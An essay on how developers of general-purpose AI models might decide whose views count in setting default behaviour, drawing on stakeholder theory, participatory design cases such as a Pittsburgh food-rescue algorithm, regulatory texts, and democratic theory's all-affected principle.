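# Who counts as a stakeholder in a general-purpose AI model

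## Stakeholders, users and general-purpose models

Developers build general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, for an open-ended range of tasks and products. Someone has to decide how such a model behaves when it has no more specific instructions, and some of the companies that make this decision now ask outsiders for their views. A stakeholder is a person or group with a claim to be considered in that decision or to have a say in it. People disagree about what gives someone such a claim. The disagreement is harder to resolve for a general-purpose model than for most technologies because the model has no fixed purpose or set of users from which a developer could draw up a list of stakeholders.

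OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes the example of a request for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) classes a reply that simply writes the plan as compliant, and one that discusses the ethics of selling cigarettes before giving the plan as a violation, on grounds of intellectual freedom and of not judging the user.

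Many people would choose a different default. A founder with a lawful business may resent a paragraph of ethics, while a doctor who treats lung cancer may consider it the minimum the model should offer. Tobacco growers and parents of teenagers also have an interest. Countries regulate the tobacco trade differently, but the same default applies in all of them until a product builder or user changes it. If OpenAI had wanted to consult people before choosing, it could have asked its paying customers, public-health officials, smokers or a cross-section of adults. For a cross-section, it would have had to decide which country's adults to ask.

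### From the developer to people who never touch the product

Researchers often call these systems foundation models, a term that dates from 2021. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) describe how a developer first pretrains a base model, which learns the statistical patterns of a vast dataset, much of it text from the internet, without anyone labelling the examples by hand. Someone then adapts the model to a particular job, for instance by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller and more specific set of examples. A company that adapts an existing model avoids the enormous cost of pretraining but inherits whatever the model learned from it, including biases.

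A chain of parties connects the people who shape a model to the people affected by its use. The developer trains the model, a product builder puts it inside an application, and a user types a request into the application. (OpenAI's own documents call the product builder a "developer".) The results can also affect people who never see the product. In the tobacco case, a software firm might sell a business-planning app that runs on OpenAI's model, and an entrepreneur might use the app to plan a cigarette company. The company's future customers and their families would have no contact with the app and probably wouldn't know that a model had any part in the business.

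A triage tool that sorts incoming patients by urgency in one hospital is a bounded deployment. It has one known task and setting, and a project team could meet most of the people concerned in person. Established methods of participation start from this sort of knowledge, which the developer of a general-purpose model lacks.

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out a Chain of Command in which OpenAI's instructions outrank those from product builders, which in turn generally outrank those from users. A small set of hard rules binds everyone, and most of these are prohibitions, for example on helping to cause direct physical harm. Most of the document consists of defaults, the model's "best guess" at what to do when nobody has stated a preference. Users can change some defaults, such as tone, simply through how they write, but others, such as objectivity, give way only to an explicit instruction.

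People who are affected by a model but neither build with it nor use it cannot give it instructions. They cannot override a default that works against them, so their protection depends on what OpenAI has written with them in mind, or on the restraint of builders and users. OpenAI does consider their interests, since one of its stated goals is to prevent serious harm "to users or others". But considering people's interests is different from giving them a say, and much of the argument over stakeholders is about that difference.

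### How human views enter a model

Developers take in human judgments by three main routes. The most heavily used is preference training, which adjusts a model so that it gives the kind of answers that raters prefer. A rater sees two answers to the same request and marks the better one. From many such comparisons the developer trains a second model, the preference model, to predict the raters' choices, and its predictions then serve as the reward while the main model practises. In the usual version the preference model gives each answer a score *s*, and the gap between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a rater will prefer answer A to answer B:

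P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

If 70 per cent of raters prefer the plain tobacco plan, the gap settles at about 0.85 in its favour. If the developer had hired raters who split 30 to 70, the gap would be the same size with the opposite sign, and training would push the model towards the ethics-first reply. The calculation does not take into account who the raters are. Suresh and colleagues found that raters are typically crowd-workers or contractors, and that most developers publish no further detail about who they were or how they were recruited. The raters also work to goals that the development team has already set.

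A written specification, by contrast, states the intended behaviour in words that outsiders can read and criticise. OpenAI trains its models to follow its Model Spec and tests them against it, but concedes that they do not yet follow it fully. Any employee can propose a change. Dozens of people have written parts of the text, and final approval rests with "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders", meaning OpenAI's own departments, such as research, legal and communications. The public can contribute through feedback forms, published criticism and what OpenAI describes as deliberate efforts to gather democratic inputs. OpenAI credits many changes to this feedback, but it decides internally which changes to adopt.

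In one experiment, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, polled about 1,000 American adults on candidate principles for a model and trained a model on those that drew wide agreement. Suresh and colleagues count this as fuller participation than rating pairs of answers. They still judge the stakes low, because participants have no guarantee of how their votes will change the model and no say in whether to build it.

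The third route is expert testing before release, usually called red teaming. A developer invites specialists in fields such as biological weapons or computer security to try to draw dangerous or faulty behaviour out of a model while it can still be corrected. The testers' judgments about what counts as a failure can change the model or the safeguards around it, even though nobody has asked them what the model should value. Developers pick testers for their expertise, so few people expect them to resemble the population.

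### The stakeholder in management theory

The word "stakeholder" came to AI from business. It appeared in an internal memo at the Stanford Research Institute in 1963, and the management scholar R. Edward Freeman made it famous with his 1984 book, *Strategic Management: A Stakeholder Approach*. The book defines a stakeholder as any person or group that influences whether an organisation achieves its objectives, or that is affected by that achievement. Freeman (2004), in *The Stakeholder Approach Revisited*, credits the idea to the Stanford institute. His own work on it began in 1977 and 1978, when he and James Emshoff developed a training course for executives at the telephone company AT&T. They took "the viewpoint of senior management", he recalls, and reasoned that managers needed a strategy for dealing with a group if it could affect the firm, or if the firm could affect it and it could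 reciprocate.

Freeman's definition of a stakeholder helps make managers look beyond their shareholders, but it is nearly useless for deciding whom to consult about a general-purpose model, because it excludes almost nobody. OpenAI, for example, gives its goal as benefiting humanity. Achieving that goal would affect every living person, so everyone qualifies as a stakeholder. Even if a developer has a narrower goal, a model used in thousands of products will affect the interests of most people in the countries where those products are sold, and of many people elsewhere.

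Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood tried to supply the missing ranking in 1997 by proposing that managers prioritize stakeholders according to three attributes: power, legitimacy and urgency. Power is the ability to impose one's will on another party. A claim is legitimate if people generally accept it as proper, and urgent if it needs immediate attention. Stakeholders with one attribute rank low, those with two rank in the middle, and those with all three rank highest. The ranking depends on which attributes managers perceive a stakeholder to have.

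The three attributes formally carry equal weight, so the test does not favour power as such, but anyone who lacks power cannot receive the highest priority. Mitchell, Agle and Wood illustrated this with the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, where local residents had legitimate and urgent claims but had to rely on other parties to press them. For an AI developer, a large corporate customer whose contract is up for renewal has all three attributes, and so does a government that is about to pass a law. Somebody who will one day live next door to the cigarette factory has no power over the developer, and can hardly make a claim look urgent to managers who have never heard of them. The theory is a persuasive account of whom managers do attend to, but a developer that used it to choose participants would mostly invite people it already listens to.

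In *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance*, Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues (2024) apply the test to AI and, drawing on earlier work by Gloria Miller, add a fourth attribute, harm, meaning how badly a project could damage a party's interests. One of their examples is software that helps Indian courts predict whether people awaiting trial will commit further crimes. They assign the defendants harm and urgency, which is enough to make them important stakeholders. Without harm, the defendants would have only urgency, and Mitchell, Agle and Wood thought that stakeholders with urgency alone deserved little more than passing attention. (One could argue that defendants also have a legitimate claim.) The addition clearly helps, but both of the paper's worked examples, the court software and a tool for diagnosing cancer, have a known use, and the assessor works out from that use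 who could be harmed.

### Users, customers, citizens and the public

Discussions of public input to AI often use several terms interchangeably, though they refer to different people. A user sends requests to a model, directly or through a product, while a customer pays for it. Many users pay nothing, and an office worker may have to use a model that their employer bought and they would never have chosen. A developer that listens to its customers will therefore hear from purchasing departments as well as from users.

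Data contributors are the people whose writing, pictures or labelling work went into training. They have affected the model, so Freeman's definition covers them, and they may have a claim to payment or to a right of refusal. But contributing data does not mean they had a say in how the model behaves. For this reason, Suresh and colleagues exclude the generic use of people's data from their survey of participation, citing research that found this sort of input nominal and extractive.

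A citizen has a claim as a member of a political community and can press it through elections, courts and legislation. That claim is strong but applies only within one state, while people in more than one country receive the default reply to the tobacco request. "The public" is the loosest of these terms, since it may mean everybody, the residents of one country, or the people who fill in a feedback form. In Anthropic's experiment it meant adults in the United States, who are a reasonable group to start with but a small share of the people a widely used model reaches.

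### What official texts ask for

In the United States, the main official text on users and stakeholders is the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Its *Appendix A* distinguishes end users, who use a system for specific purposes, from affected individuals and communities, who include everyone an AI system affects "directly or indirectly", whether or not they interact with it. This second category is nearly as broad as Freeman's definition of a stakeholder.

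NIST gives these people a more modest role. *Audience* (2023), a chapter of its framework, defines the primary audience as those who design, develop, deploy, evaluate and use AI systems and manage the risks. End users, advocacy groups and potentially impacted communities form a separate audience that "informs the primary audience". They can supply context, suggest norms and help define limits. The framework's central chapter is similarly tentative, saying that risk management should reflect diverse perspectives, "potentially including" those of people outside the organisation. GOVERN 5.1, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *GOVERN-5.1*, is firmer. It calls for policies to collect, consider, prioritise and integrate feedback from people outside the team that built or deployed the system, but NIST lets the organisation choose those people.

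The wording of NIST's framework may soon change. NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023) now carries a notice that a revision is in progress and that the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The revision might remove the 2023 text's recommendation of "demographically and disciplinarily diverse teams". The framework remains in place for now, and NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page last modified on 30 September 2026, still lists it.

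ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for organisations that develop or use AI, uses the term "interested parties" for anyone who can affect a decision, is affected by it, or believes they are affected by it. This definition is even wider than Freeman's, but the organisation determines which interested parties are relevant.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It does not define "stakeholder". Its most specific duty to identify affected people is in Article 27, which requires certain organisations that use high-risk systems, including public bodies, to list the categories of people the system is likely to affect "in the specific context". A recital suggests that these organisations could involve representatives of those groups. The Act places no matching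 duty on the developer of the underlying model, who usually could not know the context.

### Four ways to choose

None of these texts explains how a developer should choose whom to invite when it cannot invite everyone. Four selection criteria recur in research and practice. A developer can choose people because the model affects them, following the all-affected principle in democratic theory. For the tobacco default, that includes smokers and their families as well as founders. It can choose people for what they know, which would bring in doctors and economists, and perhaps also former smokers, who know about smoking from experience. It can assemble a group that mirrors a named population in age, sex, region and so on, in which case most members would have no special connection to tobacco. Or it can draw names by lot from a defined pool, so that everyone in the pool has a chance of selection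 and the developer does not choose the individuals.

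## Why methods built for a single deployment fail

Each of these criteria is fairly easy to apply in a bounded deployment. Researchers developed most methods of participation in AI in such deployments, and developers of general-purpose models have adopted those methods even though their models are not limited to one setting.

### Sharing out food in Pittsburgh

412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, moves surplus food from shops, caterers and school kitchens to food pantries, shelters and other charities. When a donor calls, a staff dispatcher picks a charity, and a volunteer who has seen the job on an app drives the food there. A dispatcher could face more than 100 donations on a busy day and often chose whichever charity was convenient, so 20 per cent of the charities received 70 per cent of the donations. In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) describe the year they spent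 working with donors, dispatchers, volunteers and charities to design an algorithm that recommends a charity for each donation.

The project began with a precise task: rank the charities that could take a given food donation. Sending food to the nearest charity saves volunteers' time, but donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so the nearest charity often serves people who need the food less. Longer trips reach needier people but make volunteers harder to find.

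The task also determined whom to ask, because donors, charities, volunteers and staff each handle a donation at a known point. The staff emailed their contact list, and the researchers accepted replies roughly in the order they arrived, checked for a mix of organisations, and limited each outside group to between five and eight people. All three employees who oversaw the matching also took part, bringing the total to 23 participants.

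Earlier interviews had shown which factors people thought relevant. The researchers settled on eight, including travel time, the poverty rate of the neighbourhood a charity serves and the number of weeks since its last donation. Each participant then answered 40 to 50 questions that described two invented charities and asked which should get the food. From the answers the researchers estimated how much weight that person gave to each factor, using a simple sum:

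value of sending the food to a charity = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Here the x's are the facts about the match and the β's are the person's weights. In a second session, participants who wanted to elaborate on their views wrote rules that awarded points for each factor. Of the fifteen people who completed every session, ten preferred the model estimated from their choices when comparing the two, and five preferred the rules they had written.

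For each new donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible charities, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. With *m* charities, first place earns *m* − 1 points, second place *m* − 2, and last place none. Lee and colleagues also asked participants how much each group should count. On average, they gave the staff 46 per cent of the votes, the charities 24, the volunteers 19 and the donors 11. Nearly everyone, including the donors, ranked the donors last or joint last. Since there were three staff models and six donor models, one employee's ranking carried about eight times the weight of one donor's.

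In the last session, participants saw their own model beside the average for each group. They also tried the tool, which showed how each group had ranked every charity it recommended. An employee learned that volunteers cared less about driving time than she had assumed. A volunteer who cared most about poverty and access to food found that the staff gave these factors little weight. She still thought the algorithm was fair, but she trusted the organisation less.

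The researchers then ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when every charity gets the same number of donations and 100 when one charity gets them all. The dispatchers' real choices scored 68 and the algorithm's 42, while picking at random would have scored 32. The algorithm also sent more food to poor neighbourhoods and cut the median trip from 6.15 miles to 5.5. These results come from a simulation. The live trial had not yet happened, so nobody knew whether volunteers would accept the trips.

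Even here, the people who eat the food were not included. 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them, for privacy reasons, and the researchers judged that recipients knew too little about how the food arrived to weigh its effects on everyone else. Charity workers spoke for them instead. All but one of the participants were white. A bounded deployment therefore does not guarantee that everyone who matters is included. But the team could name the group it had left out, knew which charities served its members, and planned to include them in the next version.

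### The same steps for a general-purpose model

A developer who tried to follow this procedure before training a general-purpose model would get stuck defining the task. The developer could say that the model should be helpful and avoid harm, but nobody could derive eight relevant factors from that, because the factors differ from one use to the next. Someone judging a reply about a tobacco company's business plan has to weigh a founder's freedom against public health. With a homework tutor, the question is how much help a child can get and still learn something. The developer is choosing defaults for both uses, and for products that nobody has thought of yet.

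Without a task, there is also no closed list of roles. "Volunteer" and "donor" are roles in one process, but a general-purpose model is used in thousands of processes, each with different roles. Designers had already met a milder form of this problem with value-sensitive design, a method that considers people who are affected by a technology without using it. *Stakeholder Participation in AI* (2021) mentions critics' complaint that this method widened participatory design to an unmanageable scale. Those critics were discussing ordinary technologies, whose indirect stakeholders at least have some connection to one product.

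The lack of a list of stakeholders undermines recruitment. 412 Food Rescue had contact details for people who were already doing the work in question. The developer of a general-purpose model can recruit enough people from its customer accounts, survey panels or platforms for small paid online jobs. But the choice of pool determines who could take part, and the developer can no longer use the task to decide which pool is right. It also cannot set each group's share of the vote as the Pittsburgh participants did, because it has no fixed set of groups.

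The next step, judging concrete cases, fails only in part. Raters in preference training do compare specific answers to specific requests, but they usually don't know the surrounding situation. A rater who compares two replies to the tobacco request doesn't know whether the plan is for a real company or a business-school assignment, or what product the request came through. The Pittsburgh participants, by contrast, knew what a donation was, who would drive it and roughly what would happen to it, and many said that the invented charities made them think of real ones.

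Finally, participants cannot trace what became of their views. In the food system, every recommendation breaks down into 23 rankings and a published set of weights, so the volunteer could see that she had been outvoted and by whom. In preference training, the developer merges many raters' choices into one preference model, so no rater can identify their own contribution to a reply. If the developer asks participants for principles instead, someone has to turn those principles into training, and participants usually cannot check how.

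### How much power participants have

A process can follow all of these steps and still leave the same people in control of the decision. The best-known tool for judging this comes from American city planning. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks forms of participation by how much power citizens have over the outcome. Its examples come from three federal programmes of the 1960s: urban renewal, anti-poverty work and Model Cities.

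Arnstein's ladder has eight rungs. The bottom two, manipulation and therapy, are not participation. The next three, informing, consultation and placation, are degrees of tokenism. People can hear and be heard, and under placation they can also advise, but officials keep the right to decide. Citizens gain increasing power on the top three rungs, from partnership, where they can negotiate, to delegated power and then citizen control. Arnstein calls participation that redistributes no power "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless" and says it lets officials claim that they considered every side.

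Her ranking implies that higher is always better, which is disputable. The Ada Lovelace Institute, in *Going public* (2023), prefers a spectrum that treats no level as better than another, arguing that different situations call for different amounts of involvement. That seems right for small choices, since few people want joint control over the wording of an error message. The argument is less reassuring when the organisation that picks the level would also have to give up power.

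*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) adapted these ideas to AI. It sorts projects into four modes according to why they involve people, what is open to decision, who takes part, and in what form. A team may *consult* people about their preferences, *include* them in discussions of particular design choices, *collaborate* with them to work out the options, or let them *own* the project and shape the whole design.

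Delgado and colleagues applied this scheme to 80 papers presented as participatory AI and found that most of the projects only consulted people, and only on narrow details. They also interviewed 12 of the researchers responsible, who often wanted to share more power but lacked the time or money. Many teams settled for human or algorithmic stand-ins for the people concerned. In the food project, charity workers represented the people who ate the food, and statistical models voted on the participants' behalf.

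On this scale, the food project arguably falls between inclusion and collaboration. Participants had a great deal of influence over one well-defined question, since the algorithm used their weights directly, which is more than most consultations offer. But 412 Food Rescue had already decided that it wanted an algorithm, the researchers chose the final factors, and a dispatcher could overrule any recommendation.

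### The participatory ceiling

Suresh and colleagues used the same four modes to classify what developers of general-purpose models do. They classified preference training as consultation on all four questions. Participants can be anyone able to supply enough ratings, and their ratings can at most change a model that already exists.

When the public helps write rules for a model, the project's purpose and choice of participants count as inclusion, but what people can change, and how, counts only as consultation. Expert testing also spans the two modes. It counts as inclusion when the testers discuss their findings with the developer's staff, who still decide what to do about them. None of the three reaches collaboration. The project that came closest, UbuntuAI, was an exploratory proposal for African artists to build a dataset of their work together and license it for payment. It dealt with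 one kind of data from one community.

Suresh and colleagues infer from this pattern that there is a "participatory ceiling", an inherent limit on how much affected communities can shape a model meant to be useful almost everywhere. They give two reasons for this limit.

One reason these methods fail is that control is centralised. Only a few organisations have the data and computing power to build such models, and most of these are companies that answer to shareholders. When the law does not hold a company liable for what others do with its model, it has little reason to work with the people those uses might harm. A formal partnership with an advocacy group also opens the company to public criticism and regulatory scrutiny. Suresh and colleagues admit that no participatory process guarantees anyone their preferred result, and that voters in an election don't choose when or how to vote. But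 they object that a company's ownership of the model puts a further barrier between the public and the decision. Losing voters can also find out how the votes were counted, while people consulted by a company may not be able to find out how it used their input.

The other reason is that participatory design has traditionally relied on what people know about their own surroundings, which is of little use for a model meant for all surroundings. Suresh and colleagues imagine asking a high-school teacher whether "being respectful" or "conveying clear intentions" is the more important value for a model. They contrast this with asking the same teacher about the risks of putting an AI tutor into their classroom. The teacher is an expert on those risks, because they know the pupils and can guess which of them would let the tutor do their homework. But their years of teaching add little to their opinion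 on how to rank the values, which is worth as much as anyone else's.

Control and universality support different conclusions. Control limits participants' power, but that could change if a legislature made developers liable or a government built a model itself. Universality limits how useful participants' knowledge can be, and it would persist under any owner. Suresh and colleagues similarly say that a university, a government or an open-source community would still need a central body to run the development. A company could also bind itself to obey a public vote on its model's principles. The voters would then have real power, but their particular experience would give them little help with the questions they were deciding. "Inherent" is therefore justified for universality but too strong for control. Suresh and colleagues propose moving most participation to layers nearer to the use, such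 as healthcare or journalism.

### What usage data can and cannot supply

Developers know more about their users than the argument so far suggests. A company that runs a model on its own servers can observe which languages people write in, roughly where they are and what they want help with. It could then invite a sample of them to take part in a consultation. These data arrive only after the first release, but they are still useful because developers keep adjusting default behaviour and training new versions. Usage data can therefore largely replace a contact list when the aim is only to consult users.

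But users are only some of the affected parties. When a landlord asks a model to compare applications for a flat, the log identifies the landlord as the user and only describes the applicants. The applicants are like the families who ate the food in Pittsburgh, except that they have nobody like the charity workers to speak for them. A developer could study its logs to learn what kinds of people its model affects indirectly, but it would have no way to reach them, and trying to identify them from someone else's conversation would be a serious breach of privacy.

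The population also changes with every product. A default that the developer sets this spring will apply in the autumn to applications that did not exist when it counted its users. A firm that builds a benefits helpline on the model may bring in a million people unlike any of the earlier ones. The developer could repeat the count and the consultation, but each count covers only products already on the market, and some harms will have happened by then. The population of a bounded deployment changes too, as volunteers leave and charities open, but within roles that the team already knows.

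### Whether people can judge principles without cases

A different objection concerns the example of the teacher. Voters in Ireland and Switzerland decide on constitutional amendments, which are general rules meant to govern situations nobody has foreseen. If people are competent to do that, a teacher is presumably competent to say what a model should value. Suresh and colleagues largely concede this, writing that participants "may be perfectly capable of abstraction and imagination". They still worry that AI hype pushes such discussions towards remote, speculative risks, and that people who already face disadvantage may find the exercise a frustrating use of their time. They also cite studies in which people reacted differently to an AI system in an abstract exercise than in a realistic task.

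The Pittsburgh project offers some direct evidence, because the same people answered the same question both by writing rules and by choosing between pairs of charities. One employee favoured poor neighbourhoods in her rules but gave more weight to driving time in her choices, because the pairs reminded her of her working day. She eventually picked the model based on her choices and described her rules as more idealistic. The director of a shelter and food pantry thought that policy should rest on principles and kept his written rules, although they matched only 76 per cent of his answers to 50 new pairs, compared with 90 per cent for the model based on his choices.

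Across Lee and colleagues' 14 participants, people's written rules agreed with about 78 per cent of their fresh choices on average, and the models learned from their earlier choices agreed with about 83 per cent. The test consisted of pairs, which may have favoured the models trained on pairs, and 14 people are too few to show that either method is better. The individual cases are more informative, because they show that asking for principles and asking about cases can bring out different views in the same person, and that people disagree about which is their real view. These differences appeared with a single task and eight familiar factors, and they are probably larger when one principle has to cover every use of a general-purpose model.

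The comparison with referendums also leaves out what happens after the vote. A constitutional amendment has a fixed legal effect, and courts then apply it to disputes in which the people concerned can argue their side. A principle for a model normally has no fixed effect and no such hearings. A developer could provide something like the hearings by giving participants worked examples, such as the tobacco request, before asking them for a rule. This would help, but whoever picks the examples would have considerable influence over the rule. A group that has just read about a founder with a lawful business may write a different rule from one that has read about a teenager who wants to know which cigarettes are mildest.

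So people can contribute to the principles of a base model, and this is compatible with the case for a ceiling. But they do so without much of what made participation valuable in places like Pittsburgh, and that part of the claim about universality still holds.

### What companies and projects have done

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, interviewed nine people who worked on participation inside commercial AI labs, and three outside experts, between spring 2022 and the following winter. The labs used participatory methods occasionally and without common standards. Consultation was the most common method, and it usually took place late in development, to get quick comments on something already built. In several cases the labs consulted specialists in law, education or health rather than members of the public. One interviewee described experts who signed non-disclosure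 agreements and whose contributions became the company's property.

Interviewees blamed too little time and money, their distance from the teams that built the products, and the lack of any reward for the work. Some were so worried about exploiting communities that they wondered whether it would be better to do nothing. One said that their company was accountable to its shareholders and customers, and that even "lukewarm" efforts were a step forward. Suresh and colleagues describe corporate control in much the same way, and the interviewees had no obvious motive to exaggerate it.

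They also found participation harder when a system had no clear use. One interviewee contrasted general-purpose technology with a medical device, which has a "very specific intended use", and another said that discussions about a particular product produced much clearer feedback. In its list of findings, the Ada Lovelace Institute says in one place that the matter needs more research and in another that participatory methods are "not well-suited" to these models. Twelve interviews are hardly enough to support the second claim. The interviews also took place before OpenAI began funding experiments in public input in May 2023, so they are better evidence about the obstacles than about what companies do today.

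*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026), a wider and more recent count, maps 131 participatory AI projects and records the stages at which people took part. A project can appear under several stages.

| Stage | Projects | Share of the 131 |
|---|---|---|
| Formulating the problem | 85 | 65% |
| Governance | 72 | 55% |
| Evaluation | 57 | 44% |
| Data collection | 37 | 28% |
| Deployment | 33 | 25% |
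| Design | 24 | 18% |
| Model training | 16 | 12% |
| Model development | 9 | 7% |

Mushkani searched mainly in English and German and concentrated on public, civic and humanitarian work, so the collection is incomplete and probably under-represents AI companies' internal projects. Only 6 of the 131 projects count as public consultation, which seems to contradict the finding by Delgado and colleagues that most projects merely consult. The difference is probably because Mushkani included only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, which excluded many consultations.

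The mapping gives no separate figure for general-purpose models, but at most 25 projects, or 19 per cent, involved people in training or developing a model of any kind, and that total would include models as small as the one in Pittsburgh. The low number does not prove that a ceiling exists, because communities may prefer to put their effort into deciding what a system is for, where a few meetings can change more than months of labelling data.

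Participation in AI projects is most common when the problem is being formulated, but the developer of a general-purpose model deliberately leaves that step to others. The Ada Lovelace Institute divides the life of an AI system into nine stages, from formulating the problem to monitoring the finished product. It argues that a lab building a base model can open only data collection and model development to the public, because other companies carry out the later stages. This is somewhat too strict, since developers also evaluate their models and could give outsiders a role in governing them.

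## Selecting people because the model affects them

The food project in Pittsburgh involved donors, charities and volunteers because decisions about donated food affected them. Many people want developers of general-purpose models to choose participants for the same reason. They usually appeal to the all-affected principle, which holds that anyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray, *The All-Affected Principle*, 2024). An early version, a maxim in the emperor Justinian's code of Roman law, required everyone to approve what affected everyone alike. The political scientist Robert Dahl, who is usually credited with the modern version, thought it was very likely the best general principle of inclusion that anyone would find. He also saw that it could extend voting rights across national borders. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that his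 people should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much.

The principle is attractive for AI because it covers people who never use a model. A hospital patient can be harmed if a model's summary of their notes leaves out an allergy. A fraudster can use a model to impersonate someone in messages asking their relatives for money. An illustrator whose pictures were in the training data may lose commissions to a model that imitates them. People not yet born will live with whatever lasting effects today's models have. A speaker of a language that the model handles badly, the only likely user among these examples, gets worse answers than an English speaker or gives up on the model.

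### The argument for including affected people

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People are entitled to influence decisions that affect their interests.
2. They hold this entitlement against companies as well as governments.
3. A developer's choice of default behaviour affects the interests of people outside the company, including people who never use the model.
4. So those people are entitled to influence the choice.

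Philosophers often defend the entitlement on grounds of autonomy. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, argue that people should direct their own lives, and that when a decision has to be collective they should at least share in making it. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, apply similar reasoning to AI. Reasonable people disagree about how a model should behave, and nobody can prove which of them is right. A developer therefore can't justify its defaults by proving them correct, and if it sets them alone or leaves the job to ethicists, it may be imposing its values on everyone else. Supporters of a democratic approach hope that giving affected people a say will make the choice legitimate without such proof.

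Many decisions affect people who have no right to a say in them. Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide?*, borrows an example from Robert Nozick: rejected suitors may be heartbroken, but they get no vote on whom someone else marries. Job candidates care more than anyone about who gets the job, yet it would be absurd to put them on the hiring committee. Defenders of the principle that everyone affected should have a say answer that it applies only within the limits of people's rights, such as the right to choose a spouse. Valentini replies that a university department can properly hire either by a vote of all its members or through a small committee with outside experts, though only the full vote fits the principle. She finds the principle more plausible as a guide to what decision-makers should take into account than as a rule for who decides.

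Miklosi (2012) objects in *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* that arguments from the principle do not specify what is wrong with being affected. This matters for the illustrator because the remedy depends on the wrong. If the wrong is that a company used her pictures without permission, the remedy is permission or payment. If it is the loss of her livelihood, she may need retraining or new copyright rules. A seat on a panel about default behaviour would not provide any of these remedies.

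Dahl's wording of the principle covers only government decisions. Most contributors to the book that Fung and Gray introduce extend it to other organisations, including companies, whose decisions have effects across borders and are often outside any government's control. One contributor, Anna Stilz, objects that churches, universities and corporations can legitimately run themselves without being democracies. Her objection is a good answer to a customer who dislikes a product and can buy another, but a weaker one to the patient, who never chose the developer and cannot switch to another.

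The premise about defaults is true, though developers rarely cause the effects alone. *The Right to AI* (2025) bases its case for public participation partly on AI's influence over loans, political content and university admissions. In each case a lender, platform or university is also involved, and people can complain to it. Similarly, a hospital decides to have a machine summarise its notes, and a fraudster decides to commit fraud, but the developer influences how often the summaries leave something out and how easy the fraud is. That influence seems enough to give the patient some claim on the developer, though the patient has a stronger claim on the hospital.

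### The boundary problem

Someone who accepts the whole argument still has to say who the affected people are. Democratic theorists call this the boundary problem, a name associated with a 1983 essay by Frederick Whelan. A group cannot settle its own membership by a vote, because someone would first have to decide who may vote. The all-affected principle seems to avoid this problem, since whether a decision affects someone looks like a matter of fact.

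Robert Goodin argued in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that the usual version of the principle is circular. Who is actually affected by a decision depends on its outcome, and the outcome depends on who takes part, so the participants cannot be identified until the decision has been made. Suppose a developer is deciding whether its model should write messages in the name of a real private individual. If the developer allows it, fraudsters will use the feature, and their victims should have had a say. If it does not, those people never become victims, so on this version they had no claim to take part.

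Goodin would count everyone whom the decision could affect. The developer takes the present situation as a baseline, lists the possible outcomes, and includes anyone whose position would change under any of them. Potential victims of impersonation then qualify whatever the developer decides. But somebody also has to choose which options to consider, and affected people have an interest in that choice too. Since the options could include almost anything, almost anyone qualifies. Goodin accepts this result, which would mean "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere". Because this is impossible, he suggests that international law could instead secure compensation for outsiders whose interests suffer.

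Most organisations can ignore the problem because their decisions have few realistic outcomes. The choice of where to send a tray of sandwiches in Pittsburgh, for example, did not affect anyone in Lisbon. The developer of a general-purpose model can't narrow the outcomes this way because it built the model for uses it doesn't yet know about. The patient, the impersonated person, the illustrator and the speaker of the neglected language all qualify, as do people not yet born, everyone who might one day be a patient, and everyone whose name a fraudster could use. This is a reason to care about the whole world's population, but it does not help a developer decide who should fill 1,000 places.

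A developer can make the principle more useful by splitting a broad decision into narrower ones. Decisions about how much to spend on improving a model's Welsh mostly affect Welsh speakers. Rules on imitating living artists mostly affect artists and the people who want pictures in their style. A recruiter could find both groups. The approach doesn't work for broad defaults, such as how cautious a model should be with medical information. Someone also still has to decide how to make the split.

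Warren (2024), in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, narrows the principle to essential interests in self-development and self-determination. That would exclude someone who merely finds a model's tone irritating. It would probably still include the patient, the illustrator and the speaker of the neglected language, whose health, livelihood and education may be at stake, along with billions of others. Fung and Gray describe a more modest use of the principle, as a tripwire. When people have important interests at stake and no way to influence the decision, that is a reason to investigate, even if the remedy turns out not to be a vote. Victims of impersonation would meet both conditions.

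People not yet born raise a separate difficulty because nobody can invite them. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that present decisions cannot affect people who live several generations from now, so leaving them out does not violate the principle. A common reason for such a view is the non-identity problem. Large decisions change who meets whom, and therefore who is born, so distant descendants usually can't complain that a different decision would have been better for them, since they would not have existed. This is hard to accept if a decision could ruin the world they live in. Tännsjö's argument also does not cover the next generation or two. Someone now alive would have to speak for them, and the developer would need a criterion other than being affected by the model to choose that person.

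### Influence in proportion to stake

If nearly everyone qualifies, a developer could still give more influence to the people with more to lose. In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. A person's stake is how much the options differ in their effect on that person's interests. They understand interests broadly, as how well someone's life goes, and strong feelings alone do not justify extra power. On this view, equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as they arguably are in national elections. When stakes are very unequal, they consider equal votes disrespectful, because such votes put the people with the most to lose under the control of people the decision hardly affects.

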